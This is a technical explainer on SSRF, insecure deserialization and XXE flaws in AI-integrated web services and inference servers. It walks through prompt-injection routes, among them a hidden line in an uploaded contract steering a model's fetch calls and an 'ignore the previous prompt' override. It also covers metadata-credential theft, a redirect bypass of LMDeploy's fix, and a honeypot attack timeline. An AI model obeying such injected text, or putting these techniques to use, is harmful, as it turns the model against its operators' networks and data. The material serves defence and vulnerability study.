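# Server-Side Request Forgery, Insecure Deserialization and XML External Entities in AI-Integrated Web Services

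## Three web vulnerabilities and the parts of an AI service they affect

Server-side request forgery (SSRF), insecure deserialization and XML external entity (XXE) attacks are long-known problems in web software that now also appear in chatbots and AI agents. SSRF lets an attacker choose where a server sends its own network requests. Insecure deserialization means rebuilding program objects from untrusted data in a way that lets the data determine which code runs or which objects the program creates. In an XXE attack, declarations inside an XML document make the parser read a file or address that the attacker names. An AI service fetches links, reloads saved conversations and opens documents that strangers wrote, so it can be vulnerable to all three.

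Security researchers refer to such flaws by their numbers in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of kinds of mistakes that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE added *CWE-502* (deserialization) in 2006, *CWE-611* (XXE) in 2007 and *CWE-918* (SSRF) in 2013. The entries on SSRF and deserialization now list AI and machine learning as a technology where the weakness is "often prevalent", but the XXE entry does not. MITRE assigns these labels by editorial judgement and gives no counts.

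A Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier refers to a specific flaw in a specific product. For example, CVE-2025-5277 is a flaw in a program that lets AI assistants run commands on Amazon's cloud. Many CVE records include a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines how hard the flaw is to exploit with how much harm follows. A score of 9.8 means that the flaw is severe, but not necessarily that anyone is exploiting it.

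### One request through a web assistant

Suppose a company runs a web assistant at assistant.example. It answers questions about uploaded documents, fetches links and remembers past sessions. A signed-in user uploads a supplier's contract as a word-processor file and asks whether it matches the terms at https://example.com/terms and beats last week's offer.

The browser sends the question and the file to the web front end, which checks the user's login and passes both to the main application. The application sends the file to a document parser. Modern word-processor files are compressed bundles of XML documents, so extracting the contract's text means running an XML parser on markup from the supplier. Last week's offer is stored in a saved session, which the application loads from its store and turns back into objects in memory.

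The application then combines its own instructions, the contract, the notes from last week and the user's question into one text, called the prompt. It sends the prompt to an inference server, which is software that runs a model and answers requests over a network. The inference server often runs on a separate machine with its own network connections and its own code for decoding incoming data.

A language model cannot open a web page. It can only produce text, and some of that text may be a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding program carries out. Here the tool call might look like this:

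```
{"tool": "fetch_page", "url": "https://example.com/terms"}
```

The application reads the tool call and passes the address to a fetcher, which sends the request from inside the company's network. The page's text goes into a second prompt, the model writes its answer, and the application saves the session for next time.

Along this route, the data crosses several trust boundaries, which are points after which a program treats data as safe or a caller as authorised. Some of these boundaries lead directly to a sink, the operation where malicious data causes harm.

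| Trust boundary | Why the data may look safe | Sink behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Browser to front end | The user has logged in, though somebody else may have written the file | None of the three yet |
| Uploaded file to document parser | It is an ordinary office document | XML parse (XXE) |
| Session store to application | It comes from the company's own database | Deserialization |
| Application to inference server | Only internal machines should be able to connect | Deserialization, or a fetch if the message contains the address of an image |
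| Model output to fetcher | The company's own model wrote it | Fetch (SSRF) |
| Fetched page to the next prompt | The user asked for the page | None directly, but the text can affect the next tool call |

The session store is probably the easiest of these to overlook. It contains material from earlier users, uploaded documents and model answers, even though its contents feel like the company's own data.

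*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes the same arrangement in general terms. In its diagram, the model sits between the front end and back-end components, including databases, XML parsers, memory stores and external tools. The model turns ordinary language into structured requests, which conventional software then processes.

Tools can be separate from the application that uses them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to outside capabilities. The application runs an MCP client, which connects to MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to AI agents. An MCP server may read local files, call a web service or run command-line programs. Developers often run these servers on their own machines or inside a trusted network, where, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out, an outside attacker may be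 unable to reach them. The model can reach them through the client, and it also reads text from outside.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives the operator's instructions and the material to be processed as one run of text, with nothing that reliably separates them. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian credit Perez and Ribeiro with the first demonstration, in which a sentence such as "ignore the previous prompt" overrode the operator's instructions. Greshake and colleagues extended the attack to indirect injection, where the attacker's instructions are in content the model reads during its normal work.

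In the running example, the supplier could hide a line in the contract, in white type on a white page, telling any AI system to fetch an internal address before answering. The user doesn't see the line and asks an ordinary question. The model reads the hidden line with the rest of the contract and may produce an unwanted tool call to fetch that address.

If the fetcher carries out that call, it becomes a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. MITRE's *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten RC1 (2025)* describes this as a product forwarding a request without preserving where it came from, so that the product itself appears to be the source. The fetcher's request reaches an internal service as a connection from a company machine, with no sign of the supplier behind it. A link-preview feature from 2010, with no language model, could also be a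 confused deputy, and most of the textbook cases below involve no AI.

### Server-side request forgery

MITRE defines SSRF as a web server retrieving the contents of a URL that it received from elsewhere without sufficiently ensuring that the request goes to the expected destination. Its illustration is a few lines of PHP, which in outline do this:

```
address = value of "url" in the user's request
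page    = fetch(address)
send page back to the user
```

This feature works as intended when the address is https://example.com/data.json. But the server can reach places that the user cannot, so an attacker can supply one of their addresses and read the reply.

Loopback addresses, chiefly 127.0.0.1, refer to the machine that makes the request. Administrators often put a control panel on the loopback address without a password because only programs on the same machine can connect to it. The fetcher runs on that machine, so it can connect too. Private addresses, such as those beginning with 10 or 192.168, belong to machines on an internal network that the public internet cannot reach directly. These machines commonly include databases, build systems and inference servers, many of which accept requests without checking who sent them.

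A rented cloud machine also has a metadata service, commonly at 169.254.169.254, which provides the machine's configuration and temporary credentials. Software on the machine can therefore obtain credentials without anyone storing them in a file. An attacker who gets the fetcher to read that address may obtain working credentials for the company's cloud account and use them to access storage or other servers, within whatever permissions the credentials have.

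The attacker may also change the type of URL. MITRE notes that a file:// URL can make some fetching code read a document from the server's disk, and that older protocols such as gopher:// can give more control over the request's contents. An attacker can also map the services running on an internal network by making the server try one port after another.

In blind SSRF, the attacker does not see the reply, but the request still takes effect. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian include an example in TicketOracle, a test application in which a chatbot answers questions about concerts. The attacker gets the chatbot to fetch an administrative address that deletes a user and, by design, returns an empty page. The chatbot then accurately reports an empty response. The attack depends on a second design error. The chatbot's tool sends only GET requests, which by web convention should retrieve information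 without changing anything, but the application deletes a user in response to one. Internal software breaks that convention often enough for the case to be realistic. Even when a request changes nothing, a blind attacker can still learn something from the server's response time or the error it returns.

### Insecure deserialization

Programs keep their working data as objects, which are structures in memory that combine values with the code that acts on them. To save an object or send it to another machine, a program serializes it into a string of bytes. Deserialization rebuilds the object from those bytes. MITRE describes the weakness as deserializing untrusted data without sufficiently ensuring that the result will be valid. This slightly understates the danger, because in the worst cases the damage happens during deserialization, before there is any result to check.

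What matters is the difference between reading data and rebuilding objects. The assistant might save a session as a plain record:

```
{"theme": "dark", "last_document": "contract-17"}
```

A program that reads this gets two pieces of text and decides for itself what to do with them. An attacker who alters the record can change the theme or point to the wrong contract. That may be a nuisance or even a privacy breach, but the set of things the program can do stays as its author wrote it. Now suppose the record also states what kind of object to build:

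```
{"make": "SessionMemory", "with": {"last_document": "contract-17"}}
```

An unsafe loader looks up whatever name follows "make", finds the code for that type of object and runs it with the values supplied. Anyone who can write the record can therefore replace SessionMemory with any other type the loader can find. If building an object of that type opens a file or starts a program, the attacker can trigger that action. Both records use JSON, a harmless text format, so the format alone does not show whether a service is safe. Some other formats, such as Python's own object format, pickle, can run code while a program loads them. *CWE-502*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), accepts the use of pickle only where the design allows no text-based alternative.

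MITRE describes how attackers chain "gadgets", pieces of existing code that call one another during deserialization until the last one does something useful to the attacker, such as opening a command shell. Large applications include many libraries that can supply gadgets, and every gadget in a chain may be legitimate code that the developer installed for another purpose. MITRE warns that removing the known gadgets is not enough, because researchers keep finding new ones.

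Verification also has to happen before deserialization. In one of MITRE's examples, a Python login routine receives a token, deserializes it and then checks the signature inside. The check itself is sound, but it comes too late, because the program must rebuild the object to reach the signature, and by then any malicious code in the token has already run. In a similar Java example, a program loads an object from a file and treats it as a user-interface button without verifying where the file came from.

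### XML external entities

XML is a text format for structured documents. An XML file may begin with a document type definition (DTD), which declares the document's structure. A DTD may also define entities, which are abbreviations that the parser expands. An internal entity stands for text in the file itself, while an external entity stands for the contents of another file or address.

```
<!DOCTYPE note [
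  <!ENTITY firm  "Example Ltd">
  <!ENTITY terms SYSTEM "https://example.com/terms.txt">
]>
<note>&firm; accepts these terms: &terms;</note>
```

A parser with external entities enabled replaces &firm; with the company's name and &terms; with text it fetches from the address. XML's designers intended this to help people assemble long documents from parts. It becomes a vulnerability when a server parses XML from an untrusted source.

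If the attacker replaces the web address with a file:// address, the parser reads a file from the server's disk and inserts its contents into the document. The attacker then needs a way to see the result. MITRE mentions that an application may echo the data back, for instance in an error message. The web assistant makes this easier because its parser passes the extracted text to the model, and the attacker can ask the model what the document says.

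If an external entity points to an http:// address, the parser sends a web request from inside the network, which has the same effect as SSRF. MITRE classifies the two flaws separately because XXE can also occur in software that isn't a server, such as a desktop program opening a file.

XML can also exhaust a server. An external entity may point to a very large file, or to a device that never stops producing data. Entity expansion has the same effect using only entities defined inside the document. The attacker defines one entity as a short piece of text, a second as ten copies of the first, a third as ten copies of the second, and so on. If the original text has *s* characters and each of *n* further levels repeats the previous one *k* times, the parser must produce *s* × *kⁿ* characters. With three characters, ten copies and nine levels, a file smaller than one kilobyte expands to three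 billion characters. MITRE's *Improper Restriction of Recursive Entity References in DTDs ('XML Entity Expansion')* lists this weakness under its own number, CWE-776, and gives the attack's popular names, "XML bomb" and "billion laughs". A parser that refuses external entities can still be vulnerable to this attack.

### A shared mistake in different categories

In all three classes, data controls which resource or object the program uses, when the program's own code should control this. In SSRF, the URL determines which machine the server contacts. In insecure deserialization, the saved record determines which type the loader builds, and in XXE, the entity declaration determines which file the parser opens. The CWE hierarchy partly reflects this similarity. MITRE places SSRF under the confused deputy, and a simplified version of its catalogue groups SSRF and XXE under externally controlled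 references to a resource. Deserialization is in a different branch, improper control of code resources, because the data determines which code is used.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer organisation, has published the best-known ranking of web risks, its Top 10, since 2003. According to NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), the 2025 list is the eighth edition. The ranking separates the three flaws further, and their places in it have changed considerably between editions.

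| Edition | SSRF | Insecure deserialization | XXE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | No category of its own | No category of its own | No category of its own |
| 2017 | No category of its own | Own category, eighth | Own category, fourth |
| 2021 | Own category, tenth | Within Software and Data Integrity Failures, eighth | Within Security Misconfiguration, fifth |
| 2025 | Within Broken Access Control, first | Within Software or Data Integrity Failures, eighth | Within Security Misconfiguration, second |

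OWASP added XXE and insecure deserialization to its Top 10 in 2017. According to OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Release Notes* (2017), test data already supported including XXE, while insecure deserialization was chosen through a survey of practitioners with more than 500 responses. By 2021 neither had its own category, and in 2025 SSRF no longer had one either.

OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) ranks whole categories, so the 2025 column does not show that SSRF is now the most serious web flaw or that XXE has become more common since 2021. Broken Access Control covers 40 weaknesses, and on average 3.73% of the tested applications had at least one of them. Security Misconfiguration covers 16 weaknesses, with an average of 3.00%, and OWASP attributes the category's rise to software whose behaviour increasingly depends on configuration. These percentages do not measure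 how often SSRF or XXE occurred. OWASP also warns that its data, from more than 2.8 million applications, reflects the past, because years may pass before testers can check for a new problem at scale. That delay matters for AI services because their tool calls and inference servers are recent additions to the web.

OWASP has a separate Top 10 for applications that use large language models (LLMs), with prompt injection listed first. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches nine of the ten risks to CWE numbers and finds no direct equivalent for the other, misinformation. Deserialization appears under "improper output handling", the risk that other software will process a model's output unsafely. SSRF and XXE are not in the table, although they seem to fit the same heading just as well when a model writes a URL for a fetcher or an XML document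 for a parser.

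## When the language model is part of the attack path, and when it is not

An attacker's data can reach a fetch, a deserialization or an XML parse by three routes, one of which does not involve the language model.

On the direct route, the attacker sends the URL, file or object straight to the software that mishandles it. With the web assistant, anyone who can connect to the inference server could send it a message containing an image URL, and the server might fetch the image before the model had produced any text. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) gives two real examples. CVE-2024-6587 is an SSRF flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to many companies' models, that lets the attacker control the destination through an ordinary parameter. CVE-2024-12029 is a deserialization flaw in InvokeAI, an image-generation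 program, that takes effect when the program loads a malicious file.

On the steered route, the attacker gets the model to write or relay the harmful value, usually through prompt injection, and a tool then acts on it. The hidden line in the supplier's contract works this way.

On the trusted-output route, the harm comes from a program that treats part of the model's answer as code. The program may be a web page that displays the answer or a parser that searches it for tool calls. Ma and colleagues give the example of CVE-2025-9141 in vLLM, a widely used inference server, which has a flaw in the code that extracts tool calls from the model's text.

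The steered and trusted-output routes overlap because a program must read the model's output in both. They differ in whether the attacker needs the model to choose an action. In the trusted-output route, the model may only repeat a string in its answer, but a page that displays the answer unsafely may still run that string as a script.

### Old flaws reached through a model

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian use the term "LLM-mediated web attacks" for attacks that pass through the model layer to a traditional sink. They argue that the damage happens when older software processes the model's output without proper checks, and that the model usually doesn't create the flaw.

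They describe eight variants. Five rest on documented cases, and they constructed the other three by analogy.

| Variant | Basis | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Documented | A plain-language request leads the model to write a query that returns a whole table of users |
| Cross-site scripting | Documented | DeepSeek's chat page runs a script contained in the model's answer |
| Template injection | Documented | An application passes the answer to a page-building engine, which runs it as code |
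| Command injection | Documented | Text in a repository file leads a coding assistant to add a command to a tool call (CVE-2025-5277) |
| Missing access check on a record | Documented | A shop's chatbot gives out other customers' addresses to anyone who guesses an order number |
| Cross-site request forgery | Constructed | A malicious page makes a signed-in browser write a false entry into an assistant's memory |
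| XXE | Constructed | A chatbot writes XML for an older system and includes a declaration that the attacker dictated |
| SSRF | Constructed | The TicketOracle chatbot fetches an internal address |

The memory attack doesn't need prompt injection at the start. The browser sends a forged request that adds a false entry to the model's memory, and the model reads that entry only later, perhaps in an unrelated conversation.

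SSRF flaws like the one in the constructed TicketOracle scenario also occur in real software. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* describes one in LangChain, a library for building applications around language models. LangChain's APIChain component gave the model a description of a web service along with the user's question, then fetched whatever address the model wrote, so a user could tell the model to write a different address. NVIDIA reported the flaw to LangChain's developers in April 2023, more than three years before Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's paper. According to OSV's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2023-32786* (2023), prompt injection lets an attacker make the service retrieve data from any URL. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) confirmed an SSRF flaw in an MCP server for web searches by having an agent trigger it.

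Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite no real case of a model writing XML that leads to XXE, and they have no deserialization variant.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's claim that the model doesn't create the flaw seems right for XXE, since a parser that resolves external entities is unsafe whoever wrote the XML. The claim is harder to defend for applications that run code written by a model. They leave out attacks on such applications because these fall outside traditional web vulnerabilities. NVIDIA's post describes one such attack on llm_math, a LangChain component that answered math questions by running Python written by the model. This is code injection, a very old weakness, but the application ran Python only because a model wrote it. Few developers would have connected a public text box directly to a Python interpreter.

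### Counting the flaws that need a model

Ma and colleagues tried to separate the two situations in public vulnerability records. They define an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability as one whose exploitation must involve a language model. An LLM-ecosystem vulnerability is in the software around a model, and an attacker can exploit it without involving the model.

They started with 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software, and searched three public databases for flaws in those components. After removing duplicates from 3,790 matches, they had 2,888 records. Five security researchers reviewed these by hand, tracing how the attacker's input reached the vulnerable operation. Each labelled every vulnerability independently before the group discussed disagreements. They left a case out of the LLM-in-the-loop group if there was too little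 evidence that a model was involved.

Of the records reviewed, 41 were classified as LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, 75 as LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities, and the remaining 2,772 as unrelated to LLMs. The resulting dataset, LiLCVE, divides the 41 into five categories.

| What happens to the model's output | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The application runs it as code or evaluates it as an expression | 20 |
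| The application runs it as a database query | 7 |
| It selects a tool or supplies the tool's arguments | 7 |
| A page displays it unsafely | 4 |
| A parser or similar code interprets it unsafely | 3 |

Almost half the flaws are in the category that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian leave out. Four kinds of injection weakness (code, database query, command and general injection) account for 65.9% of the 41. The flaws in the LLM-ecosystem group are much more like those in ordinary web software, with path traversal (reading or writing files outside the intended folder), cross-site scripting, SSRF and resource exhaustion all prominent.

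Ma and colleagues use SSRF and deserialization flaws as typical examples of the LLM-ecosystem group. They also discuss CVE-2024-11394 in Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for working with language models. The attack is ordinary deserialization, in which a malicious model file can run code when the library loads it, before the model has processed any input.

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, found a similar pattern in a different sample. They collected 295 GitHub security advisories that mention LLM-related software, published between January 2025 and January 2026, and found no new class of coding weakness. They also labelled 100 of the advisories with OWASP's risks for LLM applications. Nine of these involved deserialization; five carried the supply-chain label and four the label for poisoned data or models, though some may have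 carried both. Prompt injection and deserialization appeared together in fewer than four advisories, the minimum for the paper's list of common pairings. Attackers therefore probably exploit deserialization flaws directly more often than through prompt injection.

### Severity

Of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop flaws, 21 (51.2%) are critical. Ma and colleagues' paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for how far this exceeds the share in other groups. According to the abstract, LLM-in-the-loop flaws have 15.5% more critical cases than LLM-ecosystem flaws and 30.3% more than conventional ones. In the main text, the average gaps across several datasets are 28.8% and 35.1%. The paper also gives 15.5% as a difference in repair rates, so the abstract may contain a copying error.

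With so few cases, each flaw moves the critical share by 2.4 percentage points. The difference may also have little to do with the model, because code execution usually gets a very high severity score and is by far the largest LLM-in-the-loop category. The two LangChain flaws follow the same path from a user's text through the model to an action, but the one in llm_math, which runs code, scores 9.8, while the one in APIChain, which fetches a page, scores 7.5. Ma and colleagues compare severity between whole groups, not within one type of weakness, so their figures can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the sink.

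### What the shares depend on

The 41 flaws are 1.4% of the records Ma and colleagues reviewed, but 35% of those they considered related to LLMs. They also report that only 11 of 1,229 entries (0.9%) in an earlier dataset, LLMSCBench, needed a model to be exploited. A small share was almost inevitable because LLMSCBench covers 3,373 components and goes back to 2008, long before developers built applications around language models.

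Shifat and colleagues' labels allow another rough comparison. Of their 100 advisories, they labeled 18 with prompt injection, 12 with improper output handling and 20 with excessive agency, which means giving a model too much power or independence. Allowing for the overlaps they report, about 29 advisories had at least one of these labels. This is fairly close to 35%, but the labels describe risks and don't establish that an attack needs the model.

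The same sample raises doubts about how complete LiLCVE is. Shifat and colleagues found 226 advisories in little more than a year for packages whose main purpose is to run or coordinate language models. LiLCVE, compiled by Ma and colleagues, has only 116 LLM-related flaws from 2023 to 2025. All 116 come with a patch and working tests, so perhaps the team kept only flaws it could reproduce, although the paper doesn't list this as a condition. Whatever the reason, the 41-to-75 split is a poor estimate of how often attacks on AI software involve the model.

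The count of 41 excludes doubtful cases, which biases it downward. Shifat and colleagues point out that GitHub's advisories have no field for model involvement. A reviewer may be unable to determine it from a brief description. Selecting components from Huntr could bias the shares in either direction, and Ma and colleagues accept that they may have missed components listed elsewhere. Their data also leave out closed commercial assistants, whose owners can sometimes fix a flaw without publishing a record.

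The definition also has a problem, because whether an attacker needs the model can depend on where the same code is deployed. Ma and colleagues count CVE-2025-5273, in an MCP server called mcp-markdownify-server, as LLM-in-the-loop because exploitation depends on the model selecting a tool or supplying its arguments. But an attacker who can connect to an MCP server directly could send the same arguments without a model. The attacker needs the model if the server runs on a developer's laptop, but may not if it accepts connections from the internet.

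### Who can attack, how reliably, and what needs fixing

The route therefore changes who can attack. On the direct route, the attacker needs a connection to the vulnerable software or a way to give it a file. On the steered route, writing something the model will read can be enough. In CVE-2025-5277, the attacker only needed to put text in a repository file that a developer later opened with a coding assistant.

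Having a language model in the attack path also changes how reliably an attack works. A request sent directly to a vulnerable fetcher normally produces the same result each time, whereas a model may refuse or change the request. In TicketOracle, direct requests for internal addresses succeeded every time against one model and never against two others. The CVSS score for the APIChain flaw lists attack complexity as low and does not visibly account for this variation.

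Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 open-source MCP server repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, each by getting an agent to trigger it and produce an observable effect. Having a model in the attack path therefore doesn't guarantee safety. But they also found that agents often altered the values they passed on, for instance by escaping special characters or replacing a strange identifier with a normal one. Nobody designed this as a defence, and it probably helps less against SSRF than against command injection, because an internal web address looks like any other URL, while a command-injection string often looks malformed.

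The code that needs fixing is often the same whether or not a language model is part of the attack path. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's remedy for XXE is to disable document type definitions and external entities in the parser, as it would be without a model. Ma and colleagues describe a similar fix in LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data, where a query written by the model could create files on the server (CVE-2024-12911). The developers made the database refuse the dangerous operation but still allow ordinary reads, and this restriction applies whether a model or a person wrote the query.

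Ordinary defences are not always enough when a language model is part of the attack path. A prepared statement, the standard defence against SQL injection, fixes the structure of a query and lets the user fill in only the values. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian note that this isn't enough when the model writes the structure itself, and the application then needs further restrictions, such as a read-only database account. NVIDIA recommends giving each call to an outside service only the lowest level of privilege held by anyone who contributed text to the prompt. In the web assistant, a request made after the model had read the contract would have no more authority than the supplier. A fetcher that receives its address directly from one user doesn't need this rule. In Ma and colleagues' patches, the median number of changed lines was 43 for LLM-in-the-loop flaws and 14 for LLM-ecosystem ones, which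 suggests that LLM-in-the-loop flaws can also take more work to fix.

Developers sometimes rely on the model for defences that belong in the code. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, the source of the template-injection case above, Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents and found 34 exploitable flaws in 14 of them. Developers tended to instruct the model to reject dangerous requests, even where a check in the code would have been suitable. Microsoft's TaskWeaver, for example, had an instruction to reject any request with potential security risks. For 14 of the 34 flaws, the researchers had to get past such instructions or the model's own safeguards, and prompt injection or similar techniques worked in all 14. In a sample of sinks where their tool had found no flaw, a few had strict checks in the code, such as accepting only whole numbers, that blocked harmful input.

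## Server-side request forgery through image and file addresses sent to model servers

Many language models accept images as well as text. The software that runs them often lets a caller either include an image in the message as base64-encoded text or give a web address where the server can fetch it. vLLM's image loader, for example, accepts both.

Sending a model server the address of an image is convenient because the address is short and the picture is often on the web already. Sending the picture itself in Base64 takes four characters for every three bytes, so a 6-megabyte photograph becomes 8 megabytes of text. With many chat interfaces, the caller also has to resend the whole conversation, including the photograph, with each new question. But if the caller sends an address, the inference server has to download the picture from a location that a stranger may have chosen.

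### From the image_url field to the server's own request

Many inference servers copy the message format of OpenAI's interface so that the same client programs work with all of them. A question about a picture looks roughly like this:

```
{"role": "user", "content": [
  {"type": "text", "text": "What is in this picture?"},
  {"type": "image_url", "image_url": {"url": "https://example.com/cat.jpg"}}
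]}
```

The server typically handles the message in this order:

1. It decodes the message and finds an image_url part.
2. Its media loader looks at how the address begins. After "data:" comes the image itself, which the loader only has to decode. An address that begins with "http" needs a download.
3. The loader looks up the numerical address of example.com, connects to it from the server's own network and sends a GET request.
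4. An image library turns the reply into pixels.
5. The server converts the pixels into a form the model can process, adds the question and runs the model.
6. The model's answer goes back to the caller.

If the caller replaces example.com with an internal address, the loader connects to that instead. Training the model to refuse suspicious requests doesn't prevent this, because any check has to come before the download. vLLM's loader checks the host name against a list of permitted domains before downloading, but only if the operator has supplied a list.

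### How much the caller learns

The attacker sees the fetched content only through the model's answer, and usually only if the content is a picture. If the address leads to a scanned letter or a chart on an internal dashboard, the attacker can ask the model to transcribe or describe it. The image library normally cannot decode plain text, so the model never receives it.

A failed image request can still reveal whether a port is open, because the server may return one error when nothing accepts the connection and another when something answers with data that isn't an image. *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), a report by the cloud-security company Sysdig on an attack against the LMDeploy inference server, describes this for databases such as Redis and MySQL. These databases don't use HTTP, but the resulting error was enough to confirm that the port was open.

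If every failure produces the same error, the attacker can measure how long each response takes. A closed port often refuses a connection at once, while an address with no machine behind it may keep the loader waiting until it times out. The attacker can also supply the address of a machine they control. If a request from the server arrives there, it confirms the flaw even when the server's response contains no useful information.

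### The missing check in LMDeploy

LMDeploy is an open-source toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory for running text and vision-language models. Its load_image() function fetched any address that began with "http" without checking whether it led to an internal machine. According to GCVE's *GHSA-6W67-HWM5-92MQ* (2026), a copy of the GitHub advisory, a second function had the same flaw. By default, the server accepted connections on all network interfaces and required no API key, so anyone who could connect to a server with these settings could exploit the flaw.

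Igor Stepansky of Orca Security found the flaw, and LMDeploy's developers fixed it in version 0.12.3. OSV's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) lists a CVSS score of 7.5.

In the advisory's attack scenario, the attacker obtains cloud credentials, but the proof of concept shows only that load_image() sends a request to the address it is given. The test called load_image() directly with an address on the same machine, where a small server recorded the incoming request. The words "AWS_SECRET_KEY" appear in the output only because the tester had typed them into the address. The test doesn't show that the attacker would receive the metadata service's reply, and in the ordinary case they probably wouldn't, because the reply is text and load_image() is supposed to return an image.

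### Ten requests in eight minutes

GitHub published the advisory in its main database at 15:04 UTC on 21 April 2026. Sysdig soon put a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy online as a honeypot, a decoy built to attract and record attacks. The first attempt came at 03:35 the next morning, 12 hours and 31 minutes after publication. All ten requests came from one IP address in Hong Kong, which may have been a proxy or a rented machine.

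| Phase | Time (UTC) | Request | Probable purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 03:35:22 | Image address pointing to the metadata service's credentials | Steal cloud credentials |
| 1 | 03:37:45 | Image address on the loopback interface, at the usual Redis port | Find an internal data store |
| 2 | 03:41:07 | Image address at a public callback service | Confirm the flaw and test whether the server can reach the internet |
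| 2 | Until 03:41:58 | Three requests: the home page, the list of the server's functions, and a chat message with no image | Learn what else the server offers |
| 3 | 03:42:35 | Command to disconnect part of a model-serving cluster | Test an administrative function |
| 3 | 03:43:17 to 03:43:53 | Three image addresses on the loopback interface, at ports 8080, 3306 and 80 | Find an administration page, a MySQL database and a web server |

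Six of the ten requests used the image loader. The other four went directly to LMDeploy's own interface, so blocking internal image addresses would not have affected them.

The target was a decoy, so nobody lost any data, but the session shows what an attacker wanted and how quickly they acted. The Hacker News (2026) described the flaw as under "active exploitation in the wild", which is true only in the sense that a real attacker tried it.

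The figure of 12 hours and 31 minutes also depends on the starting point. LMDeploy's developers had published the advisory on their project page on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig does not count from that date because outsiders can't easily search such pages. But the CVE record, which names the vulnerable file and function, came out on the evening of 20 April, about 31 hours before the attack. On the other hand, one company's honeypots cover only a small part of the internet, so somebody may have attacked another server sooner.

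Sysdig stresses that no public exploit code existed and that the attacker could have built an exploit from the advisory alone. This may have taken little work, because the advisory contains a complete sample request, and the first request in the session used the same model name and metadata address. Sysdig also argues, plausibly, that language models now help attackers turn advisories into exploits within hours, but nothing in this session required such help.

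Some of Sysdig's other inferences about the attacker are also weak. It treats the three loopback probes in 36 seconds as evidence of a script, but they were 17 to 19 seconds apart, slow enough for a person to send by hand. It takes the disconnect command as evidence that the attacker understood LMDeploy's cluster design, but the attacker had just requested the server's list of functions and sent the command without naming anything to disconnect. Sysdig also attributes the attacker's switching between two models to an awareness that some models refuse suspicious input, although a refusal would have come too late to stop the fetch.

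Attackers have also targeted real organisations through SSRF in AI software. ThaiCERT's *SSRF Vulnerability in Open-Source ChatGPT Developed by Chinese Developer Exploited in Attacks* (2025) reports the security company Veriti's findings on CVE-2024-27564, a flaw in a third-party project unconnected with OpenAI's service. Veriti recorded 10,479 attack attempts in one week, all from a single address, and found that 35% of the affected organisations had inadequate protection because of misconfigured security systems. ThaiCERT does not report how many attempts succeeded.

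### The first repair and its gap

Version 0.12.3 of LMDeploy added a function that looks up the address and refuses internal ones. According to Sysdig, this function would have blocked every internal address in the April session. But it checked only the address in the message, and LMDeploy followed redirects to other addresses without checking them. An attacker could therefore supply a public address that passed the check and then redirected the server to an internal one.

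George Chen reported this second flaw privately on 12 June 2026 and received no answer, according to OX Security's *CVE-2026-63764*. Chen published it on 18 July, and the developers added a fix to the project's main code two days later. No numbered release contained the fix when OX Security wrote its report. OSV's *CVE-2026-63764* (2026) lists 0.12.3, 0.13.0 and 0.14.0 among the affected versions, so operators who upgraded as advised in April were still exposed.

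OX Security confirmed on its own machines that version 0.14.0 follows such a redirect. It warns of credential theft, and MITRE's *LMDeploy Server-Side Request Forgery via HTTP Redirect Bypass* (2026) refers to internal content leaking "through the model pipeline". Neither source demonstrates a model returning a credential in its answer. OX Security lists a severity score of 9.2, while the official record lists 7.7 under the same version of CVSS.

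### Why attackers want access to model servers

An image loader that only sends GET requests doesn't let an attacker run programs or, in LMDeploy's case, choose the data in a request's body. How useful it is to the attacker depends on what the server can reach, and Sysdig argues that model servers can reach a lot.

Models that process images usually run on rented machines with graphics processors. These machines need permission to download model files from cloud storage. Sysdig says operators often grant much broader permissions, including access to training data and sometimes the right to act in other cloud accounts. To protect the machine's credentials, Sysdig mainly recommends configuring the metadata service to require a session token, which a simple image loader can't obtain.

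Services that run beside the model server may also be useful to an attacker. These often include a Redis store, which keeps recent prompts so that the server can reuse earlier work, and a database that records each customer's usage. Some model servers also have control functions that require no login, such as LMDeploy's disconnect command. An attacker who knew or guessed the name of a running engine could have used that command to interrupt the service.

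Sysdig adds that companies often install model servers outside their normal security review and place few limits on outbound traffic. Sysdig, which sells products that detect such attacks, gives no figures for how common any of these conditions are. The ports in the April session aren't conclusive either, because an attacker exploring any web server would try Redis, MySQL and port 8080. The argument about permissions is more convincing, since a model server can't start without access to its model files.

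### Libraries that fetch an image only to measure it

An application can have the same problem even when it sends all its images to another company's model. Providers charge by the token, a small unit of text or image data, and an image's token count can depend on its width and height. LangChain's component for OpenAI's models included a function that estimated this count in advance by downloading the image to find its size.

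OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2562* (2026) describes the resulting flaw, CVE-2026-26013. The function fetched any address in a message without checking it, unless the message asked for low image detail. An application may count tokens for its logs or budget without calling a model, so a developer looking for SSRF only among the model calls could easily miss this flaw.

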